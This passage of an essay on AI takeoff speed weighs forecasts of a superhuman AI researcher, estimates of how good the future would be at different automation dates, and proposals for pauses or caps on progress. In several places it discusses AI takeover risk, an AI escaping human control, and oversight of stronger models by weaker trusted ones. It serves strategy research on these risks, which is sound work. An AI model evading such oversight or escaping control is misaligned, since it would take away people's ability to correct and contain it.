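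A forecast that moves so far on one report could move back. The group's methods also give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028, while the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

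Other readers of METR's report were less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought people should have expected most of METR's findings, since AI companies had been saying similar things for months. He also thought plans should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. He reported that Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

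These forecasts point to a takeoff of about one to three years rather than a month or a decade, provided software can drive the acceleration. Leverage is also high in that range in the simple model. But the forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. Davidson is an author of two of them, and his model appears in a third. Chan and colleagues take their range for *r* from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Whitfill is also one of Cunningham's colleagues. An error in the shared data or assumptions would affect most of these results. If software cannot drive the acceleration, we should expect a longer takeoff, at the pace of chip production.

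### What a good outcome is worth

These forecasts supply *p* but provide little evidence about how *V* varies with takeoff length. The closest thing to an estimate is Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines, which compares full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its two authors, listed as Mia and Will in its tables, each estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions being met.

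| Chance of | Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | Mia | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| | Will | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | Mia | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| | Will | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Putting people with good enough values in power | Mia | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| | Will | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection and bargaining | Mia | 50% | 55% | 40% |
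| | Will | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, as published** | Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| | Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's last column contains a small mistake. Her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so the future is worth about 75 per cent more after automation in 2035 than after automation in 2045, not the published 93 per cent. The order of the three dates stays the same.

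Both authors consider the middle date best, which partly explains why the note finds that leverage peaks at timelines of two to ten years. This peak has different causes from those in the intermediate-takeoff argument, so it isn't the support for that argument that it appears to be. Mia's estimates for concentration of power show the difference. She gave China a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all other countries if automation comes in 2027, 30 per cent if it comes in 2035 and 50 per cent if it comes in 2045. She gave the United States 85, 55 and 35 per cent. She assumed that a Chinese victory would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time, and that an American victory would do so 22, 10 and 7 per cent of the time at the three dates.

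Multiplying these out gives a total risk of about 24 per cent in 2027, 21 per cent in 2035 and 27 per cent in 2045, close to the figures in her table. If each country's chance of winning stayed at its 2027 level, the risk would fall from 24 to 14 to 11 per cent. The peak in this row therefore comes from her assumption that China is more likely to lead at later dates. Takeoff length affects the total only through the American figures, which fall partly because she expects later takeoffs to be slower.

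The rows on values and reflection differ even more between dates. Will based his guesses about values partly on which country leads and partly on how concentrated power is, short of extreme concentration. The length of takeoff affects both, but so do many other things. The note therefore supports intermediate takeoffs only indirectly, even if later takeoffs are generally slower.

That link is itself uncertain. Forethought expects an early takeoff to be fast, because AI will probably automate software research before it can speed up the slower work of designing and making chips. Altman's argument about spare computing power implies the opposite, that a 2027 takeoff might be slower than a 2035 one. If he is right, we could infer even less about takeoff length from the note.

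Its authors did not rely on the numbers. Before the exercise, they had expected the future to be better on longer timelines. Afterwards, they wrote that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have made the shortest timeline look best. They thought the important point was the method, which is to count both how much risk people can remove in each scenario and how good the future would be once they have removed it.

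The same method gives a different priority for work that aims to improve the future in worlds where AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing coups. The value of this work is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose that chance is 60 per cent if automation comes early and 90 per cent if it comes late. The same improvement is then worth 50 per cent more in the late case. Forethought concluded that such work probably has the most leverage if timelines are longer than ten years.

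Funders and researchers can also have different priorities. According to a Forethought note, the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Growth at that rate between 2027 and 2035 would multiply its resources by two to six. Funders would then have more to spend, and could perhaps spend it on AI systems that do research. Researchers who can start work today can't save their labour in the same way, which is one reason the note recommends that they focus on shorter timelines.

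### The speed to work on and the speed to hope for

Preparing for a scenario can have high leverage because the scenario is bad, which is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord could advise researchers to prepare for fast takeoffs and strategists to push for slow ones. Similarly, someone may conclude that preparation matters most if takeoff lasts a year and still do best to make takeoff last ten years.

How much effort to put into changing takeoff speed depends on how dangerous each length is. In the earlier example, an optimist put the chance of success at 80 per cent in a year-long takeoff and 95 per cent in a ten-year one, while a pessimist put them at 10 and 50 per cent. Suppose both think a year-long takeoff is 50 per cent likely. A safety project could raise the odds of success in that takeoff by half. A political campaign could move 10 percentage points of probability from the year-long takeoff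 to the ten-year one.

| | Gain from the safety project | Gain from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Pessimist | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |

The optimist should choose the safety project and the pessimist the campaign. Both results depend on the invented sizes of the two projects.

There are good reasons to expect slow takeoffs to be safer. Forethought points out that the most promising ways to prevent AI takeover use weaker, trusted systems to watch over stronger ones, which works less well when abilities rise quickly. Chan and colleagues add that some defences cannot keep up at all. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine.

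A slow takeoff has drawbacks besides the longer exposure to dangerous models that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes. Forethought thinks the years just before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics and war between great powers, which would be a reason to get through them quickly. Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

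### Efforts to slow takeoff

Cotra would have liked a one-year transition to take ten years. Kokotajlo's Plan A aims for a similar delay. In the scenario, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

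A less drastic option is to limit how far AI may advance in a given period, one of several measures that Chan and colleagues suggest governments consider. In the earlier equation, with *r* at 1.5, ten years' worth of progress takes about 20 months. If governments allowed no more than three years' worth of progress in any one year, the same progress would take about 46 months. In the simple model, the leverage of ordinary preparation would fall from 0.55 to 0.28, because society would have longer to improvise. This fall would be good news, since people would need the preparation less.

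Like other laws, such a limit has to be ready before takeoff. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to check whether companies and countries are complying, and to pause particular research at data centres. They also want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their own research, since otherwise nobody outside may know when to apply the limit. Cotra, now at METR, thought after reading its November report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A government could also abuse badly designed limits to slow down every company except one it favoured.

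MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to postpone space probes would not change the speed of AI research. Several such agreements could spread the hardest decisions over a longer period, even if nobody managed to slow the takeoff. They would do nothing about an AI that escaped human control early.

The most prominent call to slow down came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. METR's researchers, who were inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company's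 progress had doubled in speed.

This shows how little a call to slow down achieves before anyone has agreed on terms, but not that Amodei was insincere. He wanted companies to slow down together, and most of the measured acceleration came before his essay. A company that slows down alone loses ground, and Anthropic was also preparing to go public.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the many deletions from the report made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster. Such secrecy may lengthen takeoff slightly by keeping rivals behind, but it also makes it harder for governments to see that takeoff has started, which leaves them less time to respond. Letting official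 inspectors, but not competitors, see the evidence would avoid much of this conflict. McCandlish himself cited METR's review as an example of why outside evaluators are useful.

How long any slowdown could last depends on the developers who don't join it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the best closed ones. If every leading company stopped but developers of open models continued at their usual speed, the open models would catch up in about four months. A pause of that length could give a company time to isolate its computers and extend its monitoring. A pause as long as Cotra's ten years, or long enough for researchers to develop a new theory of alignment, would require governments to persuade or compel the remaining developers to stop too.
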